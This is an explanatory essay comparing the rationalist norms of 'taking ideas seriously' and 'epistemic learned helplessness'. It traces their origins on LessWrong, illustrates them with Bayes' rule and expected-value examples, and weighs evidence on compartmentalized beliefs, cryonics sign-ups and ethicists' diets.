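# Taking Ideas Seriously and Epistemic Learned Helplessness

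## What are the two norms, and what do they disagree about?

Taking ideas seriously is the practice of working out everything a new belief implies and then acting on the result. Epistemic learned helplessness is the practice of refusing to let arguments change one's degree of belief in a field where one knows one cannot tell true arguments from false ones. Both phrases come from the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around a few American blogs in the late 2000s and whose members try to reason better by studying probability and common errors of human judgment. Will Newsome used the first phrase as the title of a 2010 post on the community's main forum, but he no longer endorses the post. The second comes from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who adapted a term psychologists use for animals and people who stop trying to escape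 harm after repeated failure.

Taking ideas seriously and epistemic learned helplessness are norms in the sense that their defenders recommend them to others. According to the first, a person who can find nothing wrong with an argument should accept its conclusion, even an unpopular or inconvenient one, and then change whatever else in her thinking and her life it affects. According to the second, a person who knows that false arguments in some field would fool her should keep her existing beliefs, however good an argument there sounds. She can admit that she has no answer to it.

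Suppose a nurse at a wedding meets a man who runs a small fund that buys unpaid shipping invoices at a discount. He explains why it will return ten times her money in two years, and he has a good answer to every question she can think of. If she follows the first norm, she shouldn't reject his argument just because it sounds odd. She should either find the mistake or conclude that he is right, and if he is right, she should invest some money and reconsider her pension. If she follows the second, she considers that a practiced swindler would also have had good answers, and she keeps her savings where they are. The repost of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* includes dishonest businessmen among the people who could talk an uneducated listener into anything.

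### The community behind the phrases

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, became the main writers for a new group blog called Overcoming Bias, according to the EA Forum's entry on the history of LessWrong. The blog was about how to make one's beliefs more accurate despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and seeded it with his daily essays, known as the Sequences, which he later turned into a book. Many core members stopped posting around 2013, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, partly because the community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing and other projects took up their time. *A Brief History of LessWrong* dates the site's low point to 2015 and 2016, when some users declared it dead, and its recovery to 2017, when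 a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it.

By then Yudkowsky had spent years running the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years of founding it, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable course is to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Whether or not MIRI is right, the early reversal is a fair example of the first norm, because Yudkowsky changed his mind about one thing and redirected his organization to match.

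The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to teach such habits in person. It ran about 60 residential workshops of four and a half days each from 2012 to early 2020, and counts 1,317 alumni. Anna Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, counts about 1,900 guests because she includes everyone who came to any program at least that long. Salamon led CFAR for much of that time and calls it one of the main creators of the Bay Area rationalist community. She also acknowledges that it was never a neutral school of reasoning. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Salamon was constantly frightened about AI, and she focused most on guests who might do safety research, give money or spread the culture. So the people who taught others to follow arguments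 had one conclusion in mind, a practice Salamon now regrets. CFAR has since started again, with two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026 and another scheduled for the end of September 2026.

Alexander wrote regularly on LessWrong soon after it opened and started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. His essay on learned helplessness first appeared that January on an older personal blog. It opens with a friend in business who could not find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend told him that much of the point of CFAR was to find or create people who would believe something once someone had proved it to them. This is one friend's secondhand summary of CFAR, and Alexander cut the reference when he reposted the essay on Slate Star Codex, but the passage shows which norm he thought he was arguing against.

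Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to do it. It shares many people and much vocabulary with the rationalists, but LessWrong and Alexander's blogs had both become less common ways to first hear of it in the *EA Survey 2022*. In that survey, 22.6 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 13.5 percent from the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

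### Two steps, and how to miss either

The clearest definition of taking an idea seriously comes from a short Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer who signs as Luise. Her definition assumes that the person already agrees with the idea, and two things then have to happen.

The first step is to update every other belief that the idea bears on. For example, someone who learns that a friend has Covid should also raise her estimate of the chance that she has it herself. Luise calls the whole set of such connections a belief network. Updating it properly means following the connections, including to conclusions that seem weird. The second step is to act on the updated network.

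Luise's example is the belief that animals can suffer. In her simplified version, a person who takes it seriously should move toward the view that veganism is good. Many people fail at this first step because they find the conclusion too radical. Others agree that veganism is good but fail at the second step and keep eating as they did before.

The two failures look alike from outside, since both people order the burger. An argument might help the first person, but the second has already accepted the argument, so another one will probably do little.

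A third person also orders the burger, but the definition fits her less well. Getting from "animals can suffer" to "veganism is good" takes further premises: that farming causes a good deal of suffering, that one customer's purchases make some difference to it, and that the suffering outweighs what she would give up. If she rejects one of those premises, she has still followed her beliefs through, but reached a different conclusion. Luise briefly grants that she is leaving out more complicated belief networks. Real ones are nearly always more complicated, so it is hard to tell from a person's conduct alone whether she has failed to take an idea seriously or disagrees with one of the steps.

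A commenter under Luise's post thinks this habit is one of the things that set effective altruists and rationalists apart from other smart people, and says that effective altruists have "a taste for biting bullets". In philosophy, biting a bullet means accepting an unwelcome conclusion rather than giving up the premises that lead to it.

Luise's two steps begin after a person has come to agree with an idea, while epistemic learned helplessness concerns whether to agree with an argument in the first place. In principle, then, a person could follow both norms. Someone who knows nothing about ancient history could ignore every argument about it and still live strictly by the beliefs she does hold. The norms conflict when people add to Luise's steps a rule that they should accept any argument they cannot refute. Alexander's friend in business held that rule.

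### Bayes' rule and expected value

Two pieces of elementary mathematics make the disagreement exact. The first is Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount by which to change a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has a 2 percent chance of being true, the odds on it are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

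The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The formula follows from the usual version of the rule, P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the claim and E is the evidence. The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the formula above.

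Suppose that 2 percent of the schemes strangers pitch at weddings pay what they promise, so the prior odds that the nurse was offered a genuine fund are 1 to 49. She questioned the man for an hour and found no flaw. If the fund is genuine, the chance that she would find none is perhaps 90 percent. If it is a fraud, the chance is still 60 percent, because she has no training in finance and he has told the story many times. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 49. The hour of excellent answers has raised the probability that the fund is genuine from 2 percent to just under 3 percent.

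An auditor who hears the same pitch from the same stranger also has a 90 percent chance of finding no flaw in a genuine fund, but she would find no flaw in only 3 of 100 frauds. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.03 = 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 49, and the probability that the fund is genuine is about 38 percent. Her result differs from the first listener's only because a false argument is less likely to survive her questions.

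If a fraud is exactly as likely as a genuine fund to survive the questions, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Alexander makes this point when he calls ignoring such arguments the correct Bayesian action. If swindlers rehearse more than honest fund managers do, the ratio drops below 1, and a flawless pitch should make the nurse slightly more suspicious than she was before she heard it.

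The second tool is expected value, which bears on action. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Say the stranger wants $1,000 and promises $10,000 back. For the nurse that is a 3 percent chance of gaining $9,000 and a 97 percent chance of losing $1,000:

0.03 × $9,000 − 0.97 × $1,000 = −$700

For the auditor, the same calculation with probabilities of 38 and 62 percent gives about +$2,800. On these figures she should invest, even though she thinks the fund is probably a fraud. So it can make sense to act on an idea without thinking it more likely true than not, as long as it is probable enough given the stakes.

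If the man promises $100,000 instead of $10,000, the nurse's expected value jumps from minus $700 to plus $2,000, though she has learned nothing new about him. He can raise the promised amount without spending anything. It seems sensible for her to treat a bigger promise as less likely to be true, but then she has to decide how much less likely. The calculation also values every dollar equally, but a nurse who needs the $1,000 for rent should give its loss more weight.

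### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides think that some arguments deserve belief and others don't. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. LessWrong's entry on taking ideas seriously lists acting on new ideas sooner as an advantage, but acknowledges that people without the skills to evaluate arguments may become vulnerable to convincing but wrong ones. Both sides would tell the auditor to listen to the pitch, but they disagree about how many people can judge arguments as well as the auditor can, and on how many subjects.

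Alexander thinks very few are. He calls taking ideas seriously the wrong strategy "for 99% of people, 99% of the time", a figure he plainly meant as emphasis, since he offers no data for it. Some early readers of the essay thought he was far too gloomy. One, who signed as celandine13, had shared his worry about weird claims but concluded that judging them was not that hard. When she was confused about AI, she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who researched it. For most odd claims she would start with Wikipedia and one scholarly paper, then go on to more papers and to experts if she was still unsure and still interested. She did not need to be a fitness expert to catch a popular fitness author's arithmetic errors, or a biologist to see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000. Another reader, Chris Hallquist, had followed the debates over creationism and Christian apologetics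 through replies and counter-replies, and found that it does eventually become clear who is right.

Both readers are saying that a person's likelihood ratio can change. In the wedding example, the nurse can raise hers by taking the fund's accounts to an auditor or learning what a forged invoice looks like. After a few weeks of that, a pitch she couldn't refute would be much stronger evidence than it was at the reception. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is probably the best reply to Alexander for anyone who has the time and some relevant training. Celandine13 said herself that her education had helped a lot and that perhaps not everyone could do it.

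It leaves a harder problem, which a reader called mindstalk raised in reply to her. He knew people with science doctorates who sounded as self-aware and confident as she did and thought global warming was a hoax. Someone who overrates her own likelihood ratio can't tell from the inside that she is doing so. The second norm has a similar weakness, because it applies only to people who know they can't tell good arguments from bad in some field, and those who most need it may be the last to find out.

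Alexander and a reader called komponisto also disagreed, though neither offered figures, about whether the benefits of taking arguments more seriously would outweigh the mistakes. Komponisto thought that ordinary people already err too far toward ignoring arguments, and would gladly have accepted more homeopaths and terrorists in return for a more rational population on average. Alexander replied that if the average person became easier to persuade, the world would get many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who came out better.

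## Where did the call to take ideas seriously come from?

In essays from 2007 and 2008 that became the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward most of the reasoning behind the call to take ideas seriously. He wrote about scientists' private beliefs, what gives a person a reason to think clearly, and the fear that stops people from changing their minds. In 2010, Will Newsome gathered this reasoning under the name "taking ideas seriously".

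### Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008

In *Outside the Laboratory* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an apprentice shepherd who has learned to count sheep as they pass in and out of a fold. When someone gives him a few apples and asks how many there are, he stares blankly, because he only trained on sheep. Anyone watching would suspect that he never understood counting. Yudkowsky has a similar suspicion about an economist with a doctorate who buys a lottery ticket every week, and about a scientist who runs careful experiments at work but believes in a spirit world and admits she has no evidence for it.

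Yudkowsky thinks the scientist learned experimental method as a custom, much as people learn which fork to use for salad. She knows that journals expect experiments, but she doesn't understand that this is because nobody can draw an accurate map of a city without going out to look at it. If she answers that the spirits spoke to her in her heart, he replies that this is an observation like any other. It justifies believing in spirits only if its likelihood ratio favors them strongly enough to overcome their low prior probability. He asks his readers to apply the same rules of evidence at home as at work. He also wonders whether he can trust such a scientist in her own field, at least on questions that are still open.

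Yudkowsky has no data on whether scientists with odd private beliefs do worse science. The economist is also a weaker example than the shepherd, since she may know exactly how much a lottery ticket loses on average and think a week of daydreaming is worth the price. Yudkowsky praises Isaac Newton for discovering that planets and apples obey the same laws, but Newton also wrote at length on alchemy and biblical prophecy, and this didn't ruin his physics. The argument works better as advice to oneself than as a way to judge other people's competence.

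Knowing the right rules is little help to someone who is reluctant to apply them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Something to Protect*, argued that a rationalist must value something more than rationality. His example is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90 percent chance of saving 500, with a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives on average, but the certain option feels safer. If exactly 500 people are in danger, each has an 80 percent chance of surviving under the certain option and 90 percent under the gamble, so all of them should want the gamble. According to LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, the lesson is that it takes something really scary to make people override their intuitions with math.

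Some readers didn't accept the math. One, who signed as Anon, would save the 400 lives for certain if the choice came up only once, but would gamble if it came up repeatedly. Another, who signed as Unknown, replied that many people face one-time choices like this, so if they all played safe, far fewer people would survive overall. Unknown then compared saving 4 lives for certain with a 0.00000009 percent chance of saving 5 billion, and felt obliged to take that gamble too, because it saves 4.5 lives on average.

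A reader called Nominull had nothing desperately important to protect and asked whether he was doomed. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, because he had found his own cause without looking for it. He had left the cause out of the essay to keep it from turning into propaganda, and he expected to wait at least ten years to learn whether he had succeeded. Thirteen years later a reader asked how it had gone, and years after that another reader replied that it had not gone well.

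Yudkowsky wrote about the fear of unwelcome ideas in *Leave a Line of Retreat*, published on February 25, 2008, according to *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay. The title comes from the old military advice to leave a surrounded army a way out so that it won't fight to the death. Yudkowsky recommends leaving oneself a way out too. Before weighing the evidence for an unwelcome idea, a person should suppose it is true and picture what she would do. Someone afraid that there are no souls might find that she could sign up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body or head at death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Someone afraid that there is no God might find that she would still be moral. One commenter in the later discussion objected that picturing another world isn't an argument for anything. That is true, but Yudkowsky meant the exercise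 to make the question less frightening before anyone tried to answer it.

### Newsome's web of beliefs

Newsome published *Taking Ideas Seriously* on August 13, 2010. He moved in the circle around the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, and another of his posts, *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists*, described the latest fashion in ideas at the house for its visiting fellows. He had noticed that people found Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another member of that circle, formidable in conversation. He thought this was because both men kept their beliefs connected. When Yudkowsky first read about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world, he saw at once that it affected everything else he believed. Newsome thought that he himself would have reacted with "Wow, that's pretty neat!" and gone off to study string theory.

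Newsome's picture is much like Luise's belief network, with beliefs as nodes in a web joined by threads. He compares it to a Bayesian network, a diagram that statisticians use to show which quantities depend on which. Compartmentalization is what happens when some nodes come loose, or when a person ends up with one web for politics and a separate one for religion. Newsome thinks it is the normal condition of the average scientist. Taking an idea seriously, on his account, involves five things:

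1. Check the new idea against what you already believe. Where the two conflict, work out what has to change, and carry the change through the entire web.
2. Notice when an idea concerns something you have never formed a view about. Sketch a rough view, then see how it alters the views you already had.
3. Look for deep causes instead of accepting or dismissing the idea on its surface features. Newsome warns here against "reference class tennis", in which one person says a new company is like the early internet firms, the other says it's like every pyramid scheme, and neither looks at the company.
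4. Spell out why the idea might be right and why it might be wrong, and what would follow in each case. Leave a line of retreat in both directions.
5. Recognize when a belief about the idea, true or false, could drastically change expected utility, which is expected value measured by how much a person cares about each outcome.

Newsome asked for more than LessWrong's current entry, also called *Taking Ideas Seriously*, which defines the practice as the skill or habit of noticing when a new idea should have major ramifications. He wanted people to trace those ramifications accurately and completely, though he admitted that nobody does. He wrote that people who could bring every action and belief into line with what they knew "would be gods", and that the rest of us can only get closer.

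He listed five ideas that he thought society and LessWrong neglected: existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) and ways to prevent them; molecular nanotechnology; the singularity, especially when it might come and how to plan for it; cryonics; and world economic collapse. He admitted that he had not thought enough about bioterrorism or the effects of drugs, and that he had come late to the cosmologist Max Tegmark's theory of multiple universes. Many of these ideas already circulated in his community, and he suspected that he was missing duller ones. For example, he wrote that corn syrup might be bad for him, but nobody had ever told him to look into it.

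He took ideas seriously for the same reason as Yudkowsky, because he had something to protect. If a friend needed an operation, he read the medical literature to see whether it worked and was safe. When he learned that AI might destroy everyone he loved, he read up on that too. The operation is the more persuasive example because he could check with the friend and the surgeon and look at the published results, whereas in 2010 he had little besides arguments about AI.

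### One belief carried through the web

Newsome's best example of a change in belief with wide effects was religious deconversion, though he doesn't work through those effects. He had never deconverted himself and sometimes wished he had.

Suppose a woman who has belonged to a church all her life lowers her estimate that God exists from 95 percent to 10 percent. She also believes in an afterlife. If there is a God, she thinks an afterlife 90 percent likely, and if there is none, 2 percent. Her probability of an afterlife should then be:

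P(afterlife) = P(afterlife given God) × P(God) + P(afterlife given no God) × P(no God)

Before the change, the probability that she would see her father again was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 86 percent. Afterward it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 11 percent. If she stops believing in God but still feels 86 percent sure that she will see him again, she has failed to update a neighboring node.

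Other nodes need more thought. She had always believed prayer cured her sister, so now she should give more credit to the surgeon. The cure was also one of her reasons for believing in God, and she should check that she took it into account when she changed her mind. She rejected evolution because her pastor told her to. She now trusts his judgment less, so she has to look at the biology herself, perhaps for the first time. This is the blank part of the map in Newsome's second point.

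Next she considers morality. If she thinks cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, a mechanical update would leave her thinking that cruelty is probably fine. Most people would rightly refuse to draw that conclusion. She is likely to be surer that cruelty is wrong than she ever was that morality depends on God, so she should give up that theory instead. Changes can pass in either direction between connected beliefs, and an intolerable conclusion can be good evidence against one of the beliefs that led to it.

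Someone who never questions that theory may not get this far. According to *How to Not Lose an Argument*, a LessWrong post that builds on Yudkowsky's line of retreat, people who think morality is impossible without God have a strong incentive not to become atheists, and will use every defense they have even after they realize which way the evidence points. In *Crisis of Faith*, Yudkowsky writes that a belief is also hard to examine honestly if the person has held it for a long time, has spent money on it or declared it in public, has strong feelings about it, or has let it become part of their personality. The woman's faith has all of these features. A LessWrong commenter advised a member for whom leaving religion would have had serious consequences to decide first what he would do if he concluded there was no God, and whom to tell beforehand, and only then to take up the question.

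Finally, the changes affect her conduct. She has been giving the church $3,000 a year and most of her Sundays. She also fell out with her brother years ago and has assumed that they would reconcile in heaven. Now that she puts the probability of an afterlife at 11 percent, calling him becomes urgent, which is a small example of Newsome's fifth point.

If she was mistaken about God, all of this goes wrong at once. A belief kept separate from the rest can't do that much damage, and a commenter under Newsome's post compared this separation to the sealed compartments that keep a holed warship afloat.

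### His warning and his retraction

Near the end of the post, Newsome himself warned that taking certain ideas seriously "is not always best for your mental health", because brains are fragile and some ideas spread through a web of beliefs like viruses. He thought it was sometimes sensible to recognize this and move on to other ideas. He also wrote a short litany for readers to try, in which the speaker wishes to believe falsehoods whenever they would serve her better. The warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, because a person has to follow an idea some distance to know whether to leave it alone, and Newsome gives no advice on when to stop.

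On March 20, 2012, Newsome included *Taking Ideas Seriously* in a short list of his own writing that he repented of. He called the post "stylistically contemptible" and short on useful detail, but he mainly objected that it had helped create a norm of "pressuring people into double binds", which he said did more harm than good in the end. A double bind is a situation in which every available response counts against the person. Newsome doesn't describe the one he had in mind, but presumably someone meets a strange argument she can't answer and must either upend her life or admit that she isn't serious about the truth. He asked people to stop linking to the post and recommended one that Anna Salamon had written a month after it, on keeping beliefs in compartments, though he didn't necessarily endorse hers either.

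Readers asked for an example of the harm. One pointed to a LessWrong post that they said pushed people to confront such questions. Another dismissed that post as trolling that the site had heavily downvoted. A third guessed that Newsome meant users who had taken the danger of AI seriously and dropped everything to join the cause, and someone replied that this wasn't obviously a harm. So the retraction rests on Newsome's impression of his own community, without any documented cases. He was also in a mood to condemn everything he had written, and said his other posts "also sucked". Still, his main complaint is about what people do to each other with the idea, and it leaves open whether a person does anything wrong by tracing the consequences of her own beliefs at her own pace.

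### Do experienced rationalists take ideas more seriously?

In January 2014, a year after his essay on learned helplessness, Scott Alexander tried to find out from survey data whether LessWrong's training had any effect. He was responding to a common jibe that rationalists must be gullible, because they sign up for cryonics far more often than other people even though it probably won't work.

Alexander compared two groups in LessWrong's annual survey. The newcomers had been around for less than six months and had no karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts and comments. The experienced members had been around for more than two years and had over 1,000 points. Only 20 of the 93 newcomers had read even a quarter of the Sequences, while two-thirds of the experienced members had read nearly all of them.

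| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 134 |
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Average probability that cryonics works | 21% | 15% |
| Signed up for cryonics | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected signing up entirely | 48% | 25% |

The experienced members thought cryonics was less likely to work, but they signed up for it more often. The difference between the groups' probability estimates was only marginally significant (p < 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in ten). Alexander called marginal significance a copout, but he had found the same pattern the year before, when less experienced members gave an estimate of 15 percent and experienced members gave 12 percent.

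He explained it with a badly designed lottery that sells ten $1 tickets for a $1 million prize, so each ticket gains the buyer $99,999 on average. One man works this out and finds it curious, but buys nothing because he shares the common view that lotteries are for fools. Another does the same sum and buys all ten tickets. Alexander thought the newcomers resembled the first man. They gave a new technology a one-in-five chance of making them immortal and did nothing, while some experienced members gave it a lower chance and signed up. He didn't claim that those who signed up had made a good decision. He added that people who fall for proofs that 1 = 2 are better off not taking ideas seriously, but that progress depends on someone doing so.

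The best objection in the comments came from readers who used the public data to split the experienced members by whether they had signed up for cryonics or wanted to. The 32 who didn't want to sign up gave cryonics a median chance of 1 percent, the 44 who were still considering it gave 5 percent, and those who wanted to sign up but hadn't managed it gave 25 percent. One reader calculated that experienced members who had signed up averaged 26 percent and those who hadn't averaged 12. So the skeptics and the people who signed up were mostly different people, and Alexander's paradox came from averaging them together.

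This weakens his conclusion but doesn't refute it. The newcomers averaged 21 percent, so some of them almost certainly believed in cryonics as strongly as the members who had signed up, but none of them had. At the experienced members' rate, about 12 of the 93 newcomers would have signed up. Something besides belief separated the groups, but the survey can't show that it was rationalist training. Commenters pointed out that newcomers were probably younger, with less money and fewer chances to sign up. Experienced members might have lived in the Bay Area or had friends who had already signed up, in which case they were copying the people around them like anyone else. People who disliked cryonics might have left the site before they reached two years. Alexander didn't control for any of this, and the 13 percent of experienced members who had signed up were only about 17 people.

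Signing up for cryonics is a doubtful measure of whether someone takes the idea seriously. Newsome himself had thought hard about cryonics, concluded that it was irrational for him, and wanted to write a post advising people under 30 against it. In Alexander's figures, someone like him counts as not having acted. A member who gave cryonics a 1 percent chance and declined may also have taken the idea seriously.

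Another commenter doubted that the skill was rare outside the community. He had known people with no interest in rationality who gave up their microwave ovens after hearing that microwaved water killed plants, or threw out all their plastic dishes after one news story.

The commenters found a better illustration in computer backups. A man who used to sell and repair Macs described begging his customers to back up their data, through his shop or anyone else's. They smiled and nodded, and some came back later with a dead hard drive and no copy of their life's work. The advice is sound and easy to follow, but people still ignore it. Another commenter stopped halfway through the thread to burn his short stories onto a DVD, which took him less than five minutes. A third had kept a long written record of his predictions about Bitcoin. By those predictions, buying it was an excellent bet at every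 stage, but he barely acted on them and made far less money than he could have.

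## Is it a fault or a protection to keep beliefs apart?

Newsome thought that keeping beliefs in separate compartments was dangerous. A month after his post, Anna Salamon explained why people do it and what she thought they lost as a result. But another LessWrong writer, Phil Goetz, had argued in 2009 that this separation stops people from acting on terrible ideas, and that a little reasoning can break it down.

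### Salamon's case against compartments

In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), Salamon imagines designing an intelligent mind that learns from rewards. The designer can't reward the mind for reaching its goal, only for some sign that it has, and the mind will learn to produce the sign in any way it can. If the sign is a feeling of high status, for example, the mind may surround itself with people who agree with it. The designer also has to decide which old beliefs new evidence should change. The mind holds too many beliefs to check them all, so it needs rules of thumb, and these will miss some beliefs that should change.

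Salamon thinks human minds have both problems, and therefore two kinds of compartment. Some are accidents. Students who learn a rule of logic in class still fail the Wason card test, where they need that rule to decide which cards to turn over. People who are sure there are no ghosts get nervous in a haunted house. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a trip to Paris on which he and his wife, worried about terrorism, decided to ask for a hotel room on the side away from the American embassy. When someone at the hotel asked if they would like a better view of the embassy gardens, they said yes, and only later realized what they had done.

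Other compartments form because certain thoughts are painful. A man who has put off paying a bill feels bad whenever he thinks of it, so he stops thinking of it, and the longer he waits the harder it gets. Someone who has typed with two fingers all her life concludes that learning to type properly isn't worth the trouble. Salamon thinks these people feel a little better each time they avoid the subject, and the relief trains them to do it again, without any conscious self-deception.

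Salamon then argues that most of LessWrong's advice on forming accurate beliefs is advice on removing compartments. Having something to protect gives a person a reason to want the truth, and a line of retreat makes the truth less frightening. Plain words help too, since "Aunt Jane is dead" is more painful than "Aunt Jane passed away" because more of the brain understands it. The same methods should also make people more effective, because goals can be disconnected from the rest of the mind just as beliefs can. A woman may sincerely want to lose weight without ever picturing what it would do for her or which actions would get her there, so the goal doesn't affect what she eats at dinner. Salamon noticed that business and self-help books are full of the same techniques, but she offers no data that people who use them accomplish more. She presents her larger hope, "a rationality for the whole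 mind", as a suspicion.

A commenter objected that people who overrate their abilities tend to achieve more than realists do. In the commenter's example, a golfer plays better if he pictures each shot as a hole-in-one, and remembering that most of them won't be would only hurt him. Salamon replied that aiming at a hole-in-one is different from predicting one, because a golfer who really predicted it would bet money on it. The commenter answered that keeping the two apart is itself compartmentalizing. Salamon has the stronger argument, at least on beliefs. A golfer who would turn down the bet knows the odds, and he doesn't contradict himself by picturing the ball going in.

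### Goetz's case for blind spots

Goetz wrote *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) while reading *The Year of Living Biblically*, in which A. J. Jacobs tries to follow every commandment in the Bible for a year. The rules required Jacobs to wear tassels, tie his money to himself, refuse fruit from any tree less than five years old, and stone adulterers. Between a third and a half of Americans claim that the Bible is the word of God, but Goetz noticed that only a handful of them seemed bothered by these rules.

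People who grow up in a religion learn from those around them which parts they can safely ignore. Goetz argues that adult converts are often more zealous because they haven't learned this. He remembered missionaries' stories of new converts in remote places who refused to let women teach them, decided that everyone in the village must confess to everyone else, or trusted God to cure their diseases. He and the others in the audience would laugh a little, although the converts were only taking the Bible literally.

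The first commenter under the post had another explanation, that converts were probably zealous to begin with, because changing one's religion as an adult is a radical step. This is a serious problem for the comparison between converts and lifelong members. It matters less where a whole village converted together, but Goetz's evidence for those cases consists of stories he heard as a child.

Goetz uses "meme" to mean an idea that spreads from person to person. He thinks every culture has dangerous memes, along with a memetic immune system, the habits and blind spots that let people hold these ideas without acting on them. These defenses are often illogical, so someone who starts to demand consistency may drop a defense and keep the dangerous idea. Goetz sums this up by adapting a line of the physicist Steven Weinberg: "For a smart person to do something truly stupid, they need a theory."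 A sick man, for example, may believe that prayer cures disease but go to the doctor out of habit. If he notices the inconsistency, he can resolve it either by doubting the power of prayer or by canceling his appointment.

He then speculated that radical Islam comes from people who applied Western habits of logical argument to the Koran. His evidence was a count of 75 terrorists, many of whom had been to college. But he had no comparison group, and anyone planning an attack in the West has practical reasons to recruit educated people.

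Another of Goetz's examples works against his argument. He writes that Americans long professed that all people are equal, but had blind spots so large that the belief didn't move them to free slaves or let women vote. Those blind spots protected slaveholders, and the people who reasoned their way out of them were right. Blind spots can therefore keep people from acting on good ideas as well as bad ones, and Goetz has only rough ways to tell which kind of idea is being blocked.

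He suggests being very careful when one's views differ from those of everyone nearby, though he thinks most people are already too careful about this. He also suggests treating revulsion at one's own conclusion as a warning that a defense has been lost. But revulsion depends a good deal on upbringing, and the thought of women voting once revolted plenty of people. He concludes that simply knowing this can happen to oneself might help most.

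### Warships and weedkiller

In a comment on *Taking Ideas Seriously*, rwallace compared the mind to a warship and doubted that any intelligent person is free of ideas that would do damage if taken seriously. His example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which the biochemist Michael Behe argued that evolution can't explain the machinery of cells. Though a layman, rwallace thought he could refute every argument in the book in five minutes. He assumed that Behe's faith had influenced his science, and that Behe would have avoided a gross professional error by keeping the two apart, as most religious scientists do.

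Another reader pointed out that Behe's belief in God affected his biology, but his biology apparently didn't affect his belief in God. If both had been open to revision, the failure of his arguments might have counted against the belief that led him to them. A different reader thought keeping beliefs apart was a poor safeguard for people who never correct a mistaken belief as long as it doesn't affect their other beliefs.

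Salamon answered the warship argument at length. She agreed that a person who believes in hell but rarely thinks about it will live fairly normally, while one who works out the expected consequences may let fear of hell govern everything. She advised never letting a new claim overwrite what one already knows, including knowledge that exists only as a feeling or a habit. She also suggested asking what most people would do, or what one would do if one's own beliefs were more compartmentalized, and doing that if it seems the better choice. This concedes a good deal to the other side, since it allows that the compartmentalized self may choose better. A reader who had given up religion described similar caution. They kept their old ethics until they had good reason to change particular parts, and so did less harm during the bleak period that followed.

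A LessWrong user later defended compartments with the example of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. Suppose someone shows you a convincing argument that paraquat is a health tonic. You believe it, you want to be healthy, and you can't think of a logical reason not to drink it, but you still don't. On this view, evolution couldn't produce people who catch every bad argument, so it produced people who don't do everything their stated beliefs imply.

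Expected value explains the same refusal without any compartments. Say you are 95 percent sure of the argument. If it is right, drinking the paraquat will add a month to your life, and if it is wrong you will lose 40 years, or 480 months:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 480 = −23 months

You would need to be more than 99.8 percent sure before drinking the weedkiller made sense. Another user made much the same point without numbers, saying that people rightly want more confidence before doing something they expect to kill them than before agreeing with an argument. The person who leaves the bottle alone is also using her knowledge that weedkiller is poison to overrule something she has just heard, which looks more like connecting beliefs than keeping them apart.

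### What ethics professors eat

Paraquat is an extreme case, but people also fail to act on beliefs when nothing terrible would follow. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for this among people whose job is to think about right and wrong. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat. They checked some of the answers against what the professors had done.

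| | Ethics professors | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten mammal meat for dinner. They did not behave clearly better than the other two groups on any of the eight issues. Their behavior matched their stated views more closely than other professors' behavior did on voting, but less closely on charity.

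These totals don't prove that any particular ethicist is inconsistent, because the 40 percent who didn't condemn eating meat could account for all of the 37 percent who ate it. Asking about a single dinner also misses people who ate beef at lunch. And a professor may think eating steak is slightly wrong and order it anyway, without hiding anything from herself. Still, years of professional practice at following arguments did not close the gap between the ethicists' opinions and their meals. If beliefs about meat had much influence on what people eat, two groups that far apart in their opinions should have differed more at dinner.

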